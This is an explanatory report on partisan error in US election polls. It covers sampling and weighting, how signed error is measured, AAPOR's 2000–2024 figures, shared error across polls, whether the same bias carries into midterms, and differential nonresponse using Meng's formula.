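# Partisan error in US election polls: its direction, its causes, and whether it carries into off-year elections

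## How election polls are made and how their error is measured

An election poll asks a few hundred or a few thousand people how they plan to vote, and the pollster uses their answers to estimate how the whole electorate will vote. No poll matches the result exactly, and a miss of a point or two means little. But when most polls of an election miss toward the same party, they have a partisan error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, sets up a task force to study the polls after major elections. Its latest review, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, found that polls overstated Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024 but were close to unbiased on average in the midterms of 2018 and 2022. In 2025 and 2026 the polls understated Democrats instead. The polling analyst Morris (2026) put the 2026 miss at 3.5 points in *The bad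 news — and good news — about how the polls did*.

Partisan error can enter at any step in making a poll, and its measured size depends partly on how the analyst measures it.

### From a contact list to a published number

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, asked Americans which party's candidate they would back for Congress. Among registered voters, 43% chose the Democrat and 37% the Republican (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

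Pew first needed a sample, a set of people to ask. It keeps a standing panel of randomly selected adults who take its surveys repeatedly. Panels like this usually recruit by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every household has some chance of being invited. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC use a similar panel, and AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the people the panel misses, such as people with only a P.O. box and those in some newly built homes.

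Many election pollsters start instead from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, which commercial vendors clean up and match to phone numbers. It shows whether a person voted in past elections (never for whom) and, in some states, their party registration. This information is very useful for predicting who will vote, though the file also contains wrong matches and people who have moved away. About 60% of the pollsters who answered an AAPOR task force questionnaire, sent to the busiest pollsters of 2024, had phoned people from voter-file lists.

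The cheapest source is an opt-in panel of people who signed up on a website to take surveys, often for small payments. The chance that a given voter ended up in one is unknown. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that these panels include bogus respondents, both bots and people who just want the money, who especially distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. Pollsters try to catch them. For example, the Cook Political Report (2026), which combined an online sample with people it reached by text message, flagged anyone who gave the same answer to a whole series of questions or finished implausibly fast.

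It would be natural to assume that random samples do better, but the record is murkier than that. AAPOR found no consistent link between the type of sample and the size of the error in 2024. Morris's newsletter, Strength In Numbers, cites an analysis in which random samples missed the 2024 presidential margin by 3.3 points on average and non-random ones by 4.1, while the non-random pollsters who were open about their methods missed by only 2.3. (One of the analysts works for Verasight, a polling firm with a stake in the question.)

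Pew invited 4,173 panel members to take a survey, and 3,554 of them (85%) responded. But most of the people Pew had originally approached never joined the panel or later left it, and counting them lowers the response rate to 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. At AP-NORC, 24.9% of households joined the panel and 29.7% of the members picked for the July survey completed it, which multiply to an overall response rate of 7.4%. Phone response rates have fallen too. Pew's dropped from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Rates are low even though interviewers try repeatedly; those for Fox News call an unanswered number six times on average. A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer vote like the people who don't, but even a slight difference by party skews the sample.

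Pollsters partly correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. Suppose college graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the electorate. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half, so that the weighted sample matches the electorate. ABC News weights by age, gender, race, education, region, income and language, and also by party and 2024 vote. Almost 70% of national polls in 2024 used political weights like these, according to *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026). Weighting can't correct for differences within a group between people who respond and people who don't. If the non-graduates who answer are unlike those who hang up, giving them more weight may even make the poll less accurate. Pollsters also have considerable discretion in choosing the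 targets they weight to. When Strength In Numbers reweighted its polls from May to July 2026 using several defensible targets for party, the Democratic lead for the House moved from 7.1 points to as much as 9.2.

The last step is to decide whose answers count. Pew's July poll reached 3,554 adults, and Pew published the preferences of the 2,779 who were registered voters. Nearer an election, most pollsters narrow the sample again with a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents will vote or how likely each is to vote. A May 2026 Marquette Law School survey of 1,001 adults included 857 registered voters, of whom 576 were classed as likely voters. Some pollsters deliberately skip this step. *How our surveys work*, from the magazine The Argument, explains that the magazine weights its surveys to all registered voters because it cares more about opinion on issues than about who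 is ahead. Comparing such a poll with an election result is slightly unfair, because the poll includes people who may not vote.

### Midterms, off-years and the generic ballot

Americans elect a president every four years. They elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. The elections halfway through a president's term, such as those of 2018, 2022 and 2026, are called midterms, and most states also choose their governors then. A few states, including New Jersey and Virginia, elect theirs in odd-numbered years such as 2025.

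From here on, "off-year" describes any election without a presidential contest, including midterms. The term can also mean odd-numbered years only, which is how the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections* applies it to 2025. A claim about off-year polls can draw on hundreds of contests under the wider definition, but only a handful of governors' races under the narrower one.

Far fewer people vote in midterms than in presidential elections, and experts disagree about whether this makes polling harder or easier, though both views could be right in different years. Dimock thinks it makes polling harder, because people are bad at predicting whether they will vote and low turnout leaves more room for those predictions to be wrong. The AAPOR task force thought the midterm electorate is easier to model, because the occasional voters who are hardest to reach mostly stay home.

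Midterm pollsters also use a question called the generic ballot. They ask people which party's candidate they would vote for in their House district if the election were held today, without naming anyone. Pew's 43% to 37% is a generic-ballot result. Analysts compare such results with the national House vote, which is the total vote for all Democratic House candidates against the total for all Republican ones. The comparison is rough because some districts have no candidate from one of the parties.

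### Signed and absolute error

The margin is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, in percentage points. A poll's signed error is its margin minus the actual margin. A positive error means the poll overstated Democrats, and a negative error means it overstated Republicans.

A poll might show the Democrat at 48% and the Republican at 45% before an election that the Republican wins by 50% to 49%. In the poll, 7% are undecided or support other candidates, while in the election other candidates receive 1%. To make the two comparable, AAPOR recalculates the shares among only the two major candidates, so the Democrat's 48% in the poll becomes 48/93, or 51.6%.

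| | Poll | Result | Poll minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 48 | 49 | −1 |
| Republican | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Full margin | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Democrat, two-party share | 51.6 | 49.5 | +2.1 |
| Republican, two-party share | 48.4 | 50.5 | −2.1 |
| Two-party margin | +3.2 | −1.0 | +4.2 |

The signed error is +4.2 points on the two-party margin and half that size on either party's share. People who quote polling errors don't always say which they mean, and a 2-point error on the share is the same as a 4-point error on the margin.

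"Overstated Democrats" always refers to the margin, not to the Democratic share of the vote. The top rows of the table show that this poll overstated the Democrat's margin even though it had the Democrat's share one point too low, because it had the Republican's share five points too low. Similarly, in 2024 the polls in AAPOR's collection had the Democratic share almost exactly right on average and the Republican share 2.7 points too low.

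Absolute error is the size of a poll's miss, regardless of direction. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, gives the example of a poll that has the Democrat ahead by 2 points in a race the Democrat wins by 6. The absolute error is 4 points, and the signed error is −4 because the poll understated the Democrat's margin. Morris found that Democrats beat their 2026 polls by 3.5 points, which is a signed error of −3.5 by the same rule.

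Average absolute error and average signed error can differ widely. If one poll misses by +4 and another by −4, the average absolute error is 4, but the average signed error is zero because the misses cancel. The polls are inaccurate but have no partisan lean overall. AAPOR's averages for 2024 were 3.3 absolute and +2.7 signed. Together, these imply that misses toward Democrats contributed 3.0 points per poll and misses toward Republicans only 0.3, so about nine-tenths of the total error was toward Democrats.

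### How much of a miss is chance

Even a perfect random sample will be off by luck. For a sample of n people, the margin of error on a candidate's share p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95 samples in 100 should land within that distance of the truth. With 1,000 people and a share near one half, it comes to 3.1 points.

The error on the margin between two candidates is about twice the error on either candidate's share. If the Democrat has a share p, the Republican has 1 − p, and the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so any error in p is doubled. For example, a sample with one Democrat too many per hundred also has one Republican too few, which shifts the margin by two points. An error of 3.1 points on the share therefore becomes 6.2 points on the margin. Undecided voters reduce this slightly, to 6.0 points in a 48-to-45 poll. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin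 of error* gives the example of a 5-point Republican lead in a poll with the usual ±3-point margin of error, where the true position could be anything from a 1-point deficit to an 11-point lead. Weighting increases the error further, which is presumably why Marquette reported ±3.4 points for its 1,001 adults when the formula gives ±3.1.

The +4.2 in the worked example is no evidence of bias, because a single poll of 1,000 people can miss by that much through chance alone. Averaging ten independent polls of that size shrinks the chance error on the margin to about 2 points (6.2 divided by the square root of ten). But it can't shrink the error that all ten polls share, perhaps because the same sort of voter ignores every pollster. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), a statistical study of state polls, splits poll error into a bias common to the polls of one election and a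 variance around it. Nearly all arguments about partisan error are about the common bias.

Election polls have much larger errors than the margin-of-error formula predicts. Strength In Numbers' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% that the formula predicts. The least accurate 5% missed by about 13 points or more, compared with a theoretical threshold of about 7. AAPOR's public primer, *Polling Accuracy*, suggests doubling the reported margin of error.

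Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to publish a total margin of error that covers nonresponse as well as sampling. They start from the case where the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't answer. In that case, if 3% respond and split evenly, the true share could lie anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%. Pollsters narrow this range by making assumptions about the other 97%, and those assumptions can be wrong for every pollster at once.

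### The choices behind an error figure

The measured error of election polls depends on which polls are included, how they are weighted, and how they are compared with the result. AAPOR's rules for 2024 are a good model because its task force documented them all. The task force gathered every public poll it could find and kept the 403 whose interviewing ended between October 23 and November 5, Election Day. Since one survey can cover several races, such as president and Senate in the same state, these yielded 611 race estimates, which are the units in its averages. If a pollster published several versions of one estimate, together they counted as one. The task force weighted tracking polls with overlapping interviews by their share of new days, so a poll with two new days out of four counted as half a poll. When an independent ran in place of a major-party candidate, as Dan Osborn did in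 Nebraska's Senate race, the task force treated him as that party's candidate. It then compared the two-party margin in each estimate with the margin in the certified returns.

Analysts of the 2026 midterms chose differently, partly because they wanted to publish sooner. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, compared polling averages with unofficial counts eight days after the vote. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, did so the afternoon after Election Day.

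| Analysis | What it compares | Polls used | Vote count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR, for 2024 | 611 estimates in 95 contests | Last two weeks | Certified |
| Morris, for 2026 | An average for each race, plus the generic ballot | Last three weeks | At least 95% counted in each race |
| Keeter, for 2026 | Averages from three websites in 27 Senate and governor races, plus the House vote | Final averages | Unofficial, November 11 |
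| Stevenson, November 4 | One website's averages in the races with the biggest misses | Final averages | Partial, 2 p.m. the next day |
| Stevenson, November 24 | Five pollsters in six close Senate races | Each pollster's final poll | Final margin |

Averaging polls before measuring their error can reduce the error a lot or hardly at all. In Georgia in 2024, individual presidential polls missed by 1.2 points on average, but the average of those polls missed by only 0.6 because some of the errors canceled. National polls missed by 2.6 points individually and 2.5 when averaged, because nearly all of them missed in the same direction.

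The length of the window made little difference in 2024. AAPOR's signed error was +2.7 over the last two weeks and +2.5 over both the last week and the last three days. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) mentions earlier studies that used cutoffs of 13 and 7 days. In some years, the choice of which polls to count matters more. For national polls in 2000, earlier AAPOR reports gave a signed error of −1.1. The new task force got −3.3, largely because it used all polls from the last two weeks, while the earlier reports used only final polls from a limited set of pollsters.

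The choice between the two-party margin and the full margin matters little late in a campaign but more early on, when many voters are undecided. For example, Pew's July result of 43% to 37% is +6 on the full margin and +7.5 on the two-party margin.

Measuring poll error against early counts is the riskiest shortcut, because some states accept mailed ballots that arrive days or weeks after the election, and these may not split like the rest. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) appeared on November 4, 2026, the day after the election. Nine days later, Morris ranked the 2026 miss fourth-largest since 1998, behind 1998, 2016 and 2020. Late ballots may not fully explain the difference, since the two may also have used different polls and races, but a ranking made the morning after an election deserves little weight.

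The mix of races in a collection of polls probably affects its average error most. In 2024 the average absolute error was 2.3 points for presidential polls in the seven swing states, 4.3 for those in other states, 5.0 for governors' races and 7.0 for House districts. A collection with many swing-state presidential polls, such as AAPOR's, will therefore make polls look more accurate. Those polls accounted for 190 of AAPOR's 611 estimates. Counting each race once, as Morris does, gives more weight to races with few polls. A list of the biggest misses doesn't show the size of the typical miss.

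### What public polls leave out

These analyses cover only published polls. Campaigns commission many polls for their own use and release some of them when the results suit their message. A party that publishes only its good polls will shift the public average in its favor, even if each poll is sound. Selective release can also make a partisan pollster look skilled. AAPOR found that Republican firms were slightly more accurate in 2024, but noted that routinely releasing Republican-friendly numbers would produce the same result in any year when the other polls lean Democratic. The same comparison for 2022 showed no such advantage.

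The gaps in polling are widest in House races, where public polls are scarce and campaigns pay for many of them. AAPOR found usable polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign in only 20 of the 435 districts, so analysts mostly have to rely on the generic ballot for the House as a whole.

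## The direction of polling error from 2000 to 2024

The AAPOR task force applied its 2024 rules to earlier elections as well, so its figures are comparable from year to year. These are its average errors, in points, for presidential polls from the last two weeks of each campaign:

| Year | Signed, national | Signed, state | Absolute, national | Absolute, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
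| 2004 | +1.4 | +1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2008 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | −3.0 | −1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | +1.0 | +3.3 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | +3.7 | +4.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | +2.5 | +2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Before 2016, the error had no consistent direction. Polls overstated Republicans in 2000 and 2012, overstated Democrats a little in 2004, and were almost perfectly balanced in 2008. The national figure for 2000 is the least certain, since AAPOR's earlier reports put it at −1.1. From 2016 on, every signed error is positive, meaning that polls overstated Democrats.

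The 2016 national polls had the smallest absolute error of the seven elections, although people remember 2016 as the year the polls failed. The state polls did fail, missing by 5.7 points on average, and presidential elections are decided state by state.

### A small error in 2024, nearly all in one direction

The 2024 polling errors were small by historical standards. AAPOR found that state presidential polls had their lowest average error since 1944. A few days after the election, Morris (2024), in *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, estimated the average miss in competitive states at 2.9 points, compared with about 4.7 in both 2016 and 2020. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that 2024 had the lowest average error of any cycle in forecaster Nate Silver's records, which go back to 1998.

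But about 93% of the total error in state polls in 2024 was toward Democrats, compared with 92% in 2020 and 79% in 2016. Error was also one-sided in earlier elections, sometimes toward Republicans. In national polls, about 98% of the error was toward Democrats in 2024, and about 98% was toward Republicans in 2012.

In all seven swing states of 2024, the average poll overstated the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. The average error ranged from +0.6 points in Georgia to +3.3 in Arizona. A few very bad polls, including one in New Hampshire that was off by 25.6 points, raised the averages, but they didn't cause the overall overstatement, since the median signed error across all contests was still +2.1, compared with a mean of +2.7.

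Absolute errors fell in 2024 partly because the polls agreed with each other more. In swing states with at least five late polls, the standard deviation of the polls' margins was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Closer agreement makes the typical poll more accurate but doesn't reduce an error that all the polls share. AAPOR thinks pollsters' methods had become more alike, particularly in how they weighted their samples by politics.

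Even a small polling error can put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race. In 2024, the average late poll had Harris ahead by 1.0 point in Michigan and 0.7 in Wisconsin, and tied with Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, but Trump won all three states. Only 30% of late national polls had the popular-vote winner ahead. Silver Bulletin found that polls of all kinds had the right winner ahead 70% of the time that year, the lowest rate in its records. The low rate reflects how close the races were more than the quality of the polls, since polls showing a lead of under 3 points have historically had the right winner ahead only 56% of the time.

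### Presidential years and midterms

AAPOR and Silver Bulletin have also averaged the signed error over presidential, Senate, governor and House polls together. Silver Bulletin uses polls from the last three weeks of each campaign instead of the last two.

| Year | Election | AAPOR | Silver Bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Presidential | +3.1 | +3 |
| 2018 | Midterm | +0.1 | Slightly negative |
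| 2020 | Presidential | +4.6 | +4.7 |
| 2022 | Midterm | −0.6 | Positive, but much smaller than in 2020 |
| 2024 | Presidential | +2.7 | +2.9 |

The two series agree to within 0.2 points for the presidential years. They have opposite signs for both midterms, but neither has a large error in those years. In AAPOR's figures, the error averages +3.5 points across the three presidential years and about −0.3 across the two midterms.

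Some individual midterm polls missed by much more than the midterm averages suggest. Senate polls in 2022 had a signed error of only −1.2 points, but they missed by 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.3 in 2024. The 2022 misses partly canceled because, spread across all polls, they came to about 3.0 points toward Republicans and 1.8 toward Democrats. An average of many Senate polls was therefore more accurate in 2022 than in 2024, though a single poll was typically less accurate.

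The contrast between presidential years and midterms is striking, but it rests on only five elections. If the type of election were unrelated to the error, the two lowest figures would still both fall in midterms one time in ten. The contrast is also weaker outside this period. Polls underestimated Republicans in the 2014 midterms, according to Silver Bulletin, and the 1998 midterms had one of the three largest misses in Morris's data. Polls overstated Republicans in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2012. The 2026 midterms didn't fit the pattern either, since Keeter found that polls generally understated Democrats that year.

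Trump was the Republican nominee in 2016, 2020 and 2024 and wasn't on the ballot in 2018 or 2022, so the effect of a presidential electorate can't be separated from the effect of Trump himself in these five elections. AAPOR says it is unclear whether the problem will outlast his candidacies.

### How hundreds of polls can share one error

Polls of the same election tend to miss in the same direction, so the 611 estimates behind AAPOR's 2024 average are weaker evidence of a systematic fault than 611 independent errors leaning one way would be. In 1948, for example, all the major polls that filled demographic quotas instead of sampling at random wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, and adding more quota polls would not have corrected the error.

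*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the error in polls of the same race is shared. It used 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races for president, Senate and governor between 1998 and 2014, about seven per race. Comparing several polls of a race with its known result helps separate shared bias from variance, because polls that share a bias cluster on one side of the result instead of scattering on both sides, as they do when the error is mostly variance.

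Their model treats the Republican's two-party share in poll i, written yᵢ, as a random draw:

yᵢ ~ Normal(pᵢ, σᵢ²)

logit(pᵢ) = logit(v) + α + βtᵢ

σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²

Here v is the Republican's actual share in that race, α is the bias common to all polls of the race, and βtᵢ lets the bias drift with the time left before the election. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the shares between 0 and 100%. The last line describes the scatter, which combines the ordinary chance error of a random sample of nᵢ people with τ², the extra scatter from pollsters doing things differently. *Survey Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a poll in the data that covered 609 people in Tennessee during the 2012 presidential race. For a sample of that size, the chance error alone has a standard deviation of about 2 points on the share, or 4 on the margin.

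The model doesn't separate bias from scatter perfectly. If one pollster habitually leans Republican, for example, the model counts that lean as scatter. But when the researchers ran it on simulated polls with no bias, it estimated an average bias of only about 0.2 points. They also found that noisy polls alone couldn't explain the real misses. When they simulated polls with twice the normal sampling variance, the averages were still much closer to the results than the real averages were, especially for Senate and governor.

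Their estimates are in points of the Republican share, so the error columns below show twice those values to give errors on the margin. The typical error is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared error).

| Office | Races | Polls | Typical error of one poll | Average size of shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 241 | 1,646 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Governor | 188 | 1,079 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
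| President, by state | 179 | 1,496 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

The polls of an average Senate race shared an error of about 4 points on the margin, in one direction or the other. Over the whole period, however, the errors centered on roughly zero for all three offices, so they had no lasting partisan direction. The data stop in 2014, before the three presidential elections in question, so they show how shared error normally behaves but can't rule out a change in 2016.

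Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls err in the same direction because different pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, correct their samples in similar ways, and make similar guesses about who will vote.

A simple calculation shows how much shared error limits a polling average. Suppose each poll's margin has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and all the polls share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging n polls divides the independent variance by n but leaves the shared variance alone, so the standard deviation of the average's error is

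√(3² + 4²/n)

For 25 polls this is √(9 + 0.64), or about 3.1 points.

| Polls averaged | Error with a shared part | Error if all of it were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Averaging five polls instead of one reduces the error a lot, but increasing the number from 25 to 100 hardly reduces it further. The 25 polls carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more polls could never raise that figure above 2.8. Standard deviations of 3 points for the shared error and 4 for the independent error are fairly realistic for state presidential polls. Their average shared error of 2.4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 if the errors follow a normal curve, and combining that with an independent error of 4 gives the observed total of 5. Both the shared and independent errors are larger in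 Senate polls.

Errors are also correlated across races. In the 1998–2014 data, the shared errors of two races for different offices in the same state had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. In 2024 the polls erred in the same direction in every swing state. Silver Bulletin's forecasting model allowed for such shared errors. Although the polls were close to tied, the model's most likely outcome was Trump winning all seven swing states, followed by Harris winning all seven. *A Moving Target?*, a study of 794 polls from Britain's 21 postwar general elections and a larger international collection, likewise found that a substantial part of the variation in polling error is between elections.

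As evidence of whether polls have a lasting lean, one election cycle is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds. It may be worth slightly more than one, since errors vary between places. In 2024 the average presidential poll was off by +0.6 in Georgia and +6.4 in Florida. But without data from more elections, we can't tell from the 611 estimates whether the common part of that year's error was bad luck or a permanent fault.

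### The odds of three misses in a row

If the direction of the error were a coin toss in each election, polls would miss in the same direction in three straight presidential elections one time in four. The first miss can go either way, and each of the next two has an even chance of matching it. The chance that all three misses are toward Democrats is one in eight, but that figure applies only if someone picked that direction before 2016.

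Even a one-in-four chance understates how common such runs are, because people notice them wherever they fall. Seven coin tosses, one for each presidential election from 2000 to 2024, include a run of at least three heads or three tails about two-thirds of the time.

This test leaves out the size of the errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a systematic fault. The signed errors of state polls in 2016, 2020 and 2024 were each larger than in any of the previous four elections, and they average +3.3. If the shared error varies from election to election with a standard deviation of 3 points, a three-election average that far from zero should occur by chance about one time in 18. National polls are weaker evidence. Their average over the same three elections was +2.4, which should occur about one time in six, and their errors in 2000 and 2012 were larger than those in 2016 and 2024. These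 odds are rough because the 3-point standard deviation is an estimate. They also don't account for analysts having singled out these three elections after seeing the misses.

The longer history gives little support to the idea that polls permanently lean toward one party. In AAPOR's series of presidential polls since 1940, the direction of error has changed repeatedly, and each party has been underestimated about equally often. The polls overstated Republicans in 1948, for example, and Democrats in 1964, 1980 and 1996. More recently, they overstated Republicans in 2000 and 2012, then Democrats in 2016.

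But the same history makes the recent run look a little more unusual. AAPOR says that three consecutive presidential misses in one direction have few precedents. If the direction of each miss were a coin toss, such runs would be fairly common. The 22 presidential elections from 1940 to 2024 contain 20 sets of three in a row, and on average five of those sets would match. If direction has repeated less often than chance would predict, perhaps because pollsters usually fix whatever went wrong last time, then the chance of three in a row is lower than one in four. For example, if an error had a one-in-three chance of repeating its direction at the next election, the chance of three in a row would be one in nine.

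None of these figures is small enough to settle whether the polls had a real fault that lasted from 2016 to 2024, or large enough to justify dismissing the possibility. The three errors could also have been separate and happened to point the same way. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about why the polls missed, such as whether Republicans were less willing to answer.

### Whether polls have become less accurate

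People often confuse a lasting lean toward one party with a general loss of accuracy. It is easy to argue that polls have become less accurate in general, since far fewer people answer them than in the 1990s and pollsters have replaced a few standard methods with many cheaper ones.

Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, looked for such a decline in 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. For their main test they averaged the polls from the final week of each campaign, which they had for 220 elections in 32 countries, and compared each party's share with its vote. The mean absolute error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 since 2000. (These are errors on one party's share, so they aren't comparable with AAPOR's errors on the margin.)

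In 11 countries that had regular polling from 1977 on, including the United States, the error fell by about 0.8 points over 40 years. The evidence for this decline is weaker, because it is about half as steep after controlling for party size and type of electoral system, and there is no significant trend in the error on the margin between the top two parties. No version of the test showed polls getting worse. Polls for the elections of 2015 to 2017, which included the American and British surprises, had an average error of 2.6 points for the main parties, compared with 2.3 for large parties in earlier decades.

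Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no trend either. The shared error in American state polls was about as large at the end of the period they studied as at the start, although response rates had dropped sharply. They think weighting may have dealt with the worst effects of that drop but done little about the harder problem of predicting turnout.

Both studies end before 2020, but AAPOR's figures extend to 2024. State presidential polls missed by 4.7 points in 2000, 4.8 in 2020 and 3.0 in 2024, so their accuracy did not steadily decline. Jennings and Wlezien can't say much about partisan direction because they measured absolute errors in countries with very different parties. Polls could stay equally accurate for decades and still begin to miss consistently in one direction. The American record since 2016 looks more like a consistent miss in one direction than a collapse in accuracy.

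### Why analysts disagree about 2022

Analysts agree that polls overstated Democrats in 2016, 2020 and 2024, but they disagree about the direction of the error in 2022. AAPOR reports an error of −0.6, where a negative number means that polls understated Democrats. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also describes the 2022 polls as having underestimated Democrats if anything. FiveThirtyEight, a polling site that has since closed, found almost no bias, as the news site Mediaite reported. Silver Bulletin reports a small positive error. In the series that Morris published in November 2026, polls did not understate Democrats overall in any cycle between 2012 and 2026, including 2022.

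Morris has reported polling errors in both directions for 2022. In an August post about Senate polls, Morris (2026) found that the final polls overstated Republicans by about 3 points in competitive races. This doesn't necessarily contradict his November series, which also covers governor races, House races and Senate races that weren't close. The polls could have overstated Republicans in competitive Senate races and Democrats elsewhere.

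Averaging over polls instead of races can change the sign of the average error. Suppose that eight close races have 15 polls each, all with an error of −3, and that 12 quieter races have three polls each, all with an error of +3. The average over all 156 polls is −1.6, because most of the polls are in the close races. The average over the 20 races is +0.6. Someone could honestly report either number as the partisan error of that year's polls. AAPOR averages over polls, while Morris averages over races.

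The weighting of pollsters also affects the average. Silver Bulletin limits the influence of busy pollsters by weighting each poll by one over the square root of the number of polls its pollster released for that type of election. A firm with 16 polls therefore counts four times as much as a firm with one poll, instead of 16 times as much. If the busiest firms lean toward one party, this weighting moves the average toward the other.

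Leaving out partisan pollsters also changes the measured error. The Bulwark's *The (Nonpartisan) Polls Were Fine, Actually* blamed much of the confusion about 2022 on partisan firms, some of which had reported huge Republican gains among Black voters in Georgia that no other pollsters found. Dropping polls like these would move a negative error for 2022 closer to zero, and perhaps make it positive.

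The treatment of undecided voters affects what counts as a polling error. If polls have a race tied at 46% each and the last 8% split six to two for the Republican, the Republican wins by 4 points. The polls have an error of +4, even though every respondent told the truth and the sample was perfect. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* attributes a sizable part of the unusually high shared error of 2016 to that year's many undecided voters. Standard models of polling error are also very sensitive to how long before the election the polls were taken, according to *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*.

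These choices are unlikely to reverse the sign of an error as large as the +4.6 of 2020, and the two independent series for the presidential years are nearly identical. But these choices can easily move an average by a point, which is more than the measured error in either 2018 or 2022. The overall error in both midterms is best read as close to zero, with its sign unknown.

The sign of the 2022 error still matters when counting consecutive misses. In Morris's November series, the polls leaned toward Democrats in all six cycles from 2014 to 2024. If the direction of each miss were a coin toss, six in a row in the same direction would happen one time in 32. With AAPOR's figure of −0.6 for 2022, the run ends at four, which would happen one time in eight. A difference of perhaps a point in a single midterm therefore makes the evidence for a lasting lean look four times stronger.

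## Unequal willingness to answer polls

Differential nonresponse occurs when one party's supporters are more likely than the other's to answer a poll. It is a plausible cause of the errors of 2016, 2020 and 2024 because it can affect every pollster in the same way and because a very small difference is enough to produce them.

### How a tiny gap becomes a 5-point error

Suppose a race is tied, and a pollster contacts 50,000 Democrats and 50,000 Republicans. If 1.05% of the Democrats and 0.95% of the Republicans answer, the sample contains 525 Democrats and 475 Republicans. The poll shows the Democrat ahead 52.5% to 47.5%, a signed error of +5, even though the pollster chose people at random and everyone who answered told the truth.

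A larger sample doesn't remove this error. If the pollster contacts ten times as many people, 5,250 Democrats and 4,750 Republicans answer, and the false lead is still 5 points. But the margin of error on the lead shrinks from about 6 points to about 2, so the larger poll seems to rule out a tie, which was within the smaller poll's margin of error.

If Democrats in an evenly split electorate respond at rate d and Republicans at rate r, the error on the margin is

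(d − r) / (d + r)

The error depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 10.5% and 9.5% would cause the same error. A gap of 0.1 percentage points between the rates causes a 5-point error when 1% of people respond, but an error of only about 0.14 points when 36% respond, as in Pew's phone polls of 1997. A low response rate doesn't create a gap between the parties, but it means that a gap too small to notice can change which candidate leads in a poll.

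By the same formula, if nonresponse caused the whole 2024 error of +2.7, Democrats were about 6% more likely than Republicans to end up in the weighted samples. For the 2020 error of +4.6, the difference would be about 10%.

### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave a general formula for the error of a sample, whether or not it is random:

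sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In an election poll, the two averages are a candidate's share among the respondents and the candidate's share among all voters. The other terms are:

- f is the fraction of all voters who end up in the sample. The term √((1 − f)/f) is zero if everyone answers and becomes very large when few people do.
- σ is the standard deviation of the vote, which measures how much voters differ. For a candidate with share p it is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.5 in a tied race. If all voters agreed, σ would be zero and it wouldn't matter who answered.
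- ρ is the correlation, across all voters, between answering the poll and supporting the candidate. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive when the candidate's supporters answer more than other people.

The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate ρ before the election, because it depends on how the people who didn't answer will vote.

In the worked example, suppose the pollster tries to contact the whole electorate and 1% of voters answer. Then √(0.99/0.01) is 9.95, σ is 0.5, and ρ is about 0.005. Their product is 0.025, which is an error of 2.5 points on the Democratic share and 5 points on the margin.

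Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey in 2016 and supporting Trump, which would be negligible in most research. He calculated that with this correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400.

Because √((1 − f)/f) shrinks as f grows, more respondents reduce the error if ρ stays the same. But when a pollster contacts more people and the response rates don't change, ρ grows just enough to cancel the gain. In an electorate of 150 million with the response rates above, ρ is 0.00013 for a poll of 1,000 and 0.00041 for a poll of 10,000, and both polls are off by 2.5 points on the share. In a true random sample, ρ differs from zero only by luck. Its typical size in this electorate is about 0.00008 at any sample size, so a larger random sample is more accurate.

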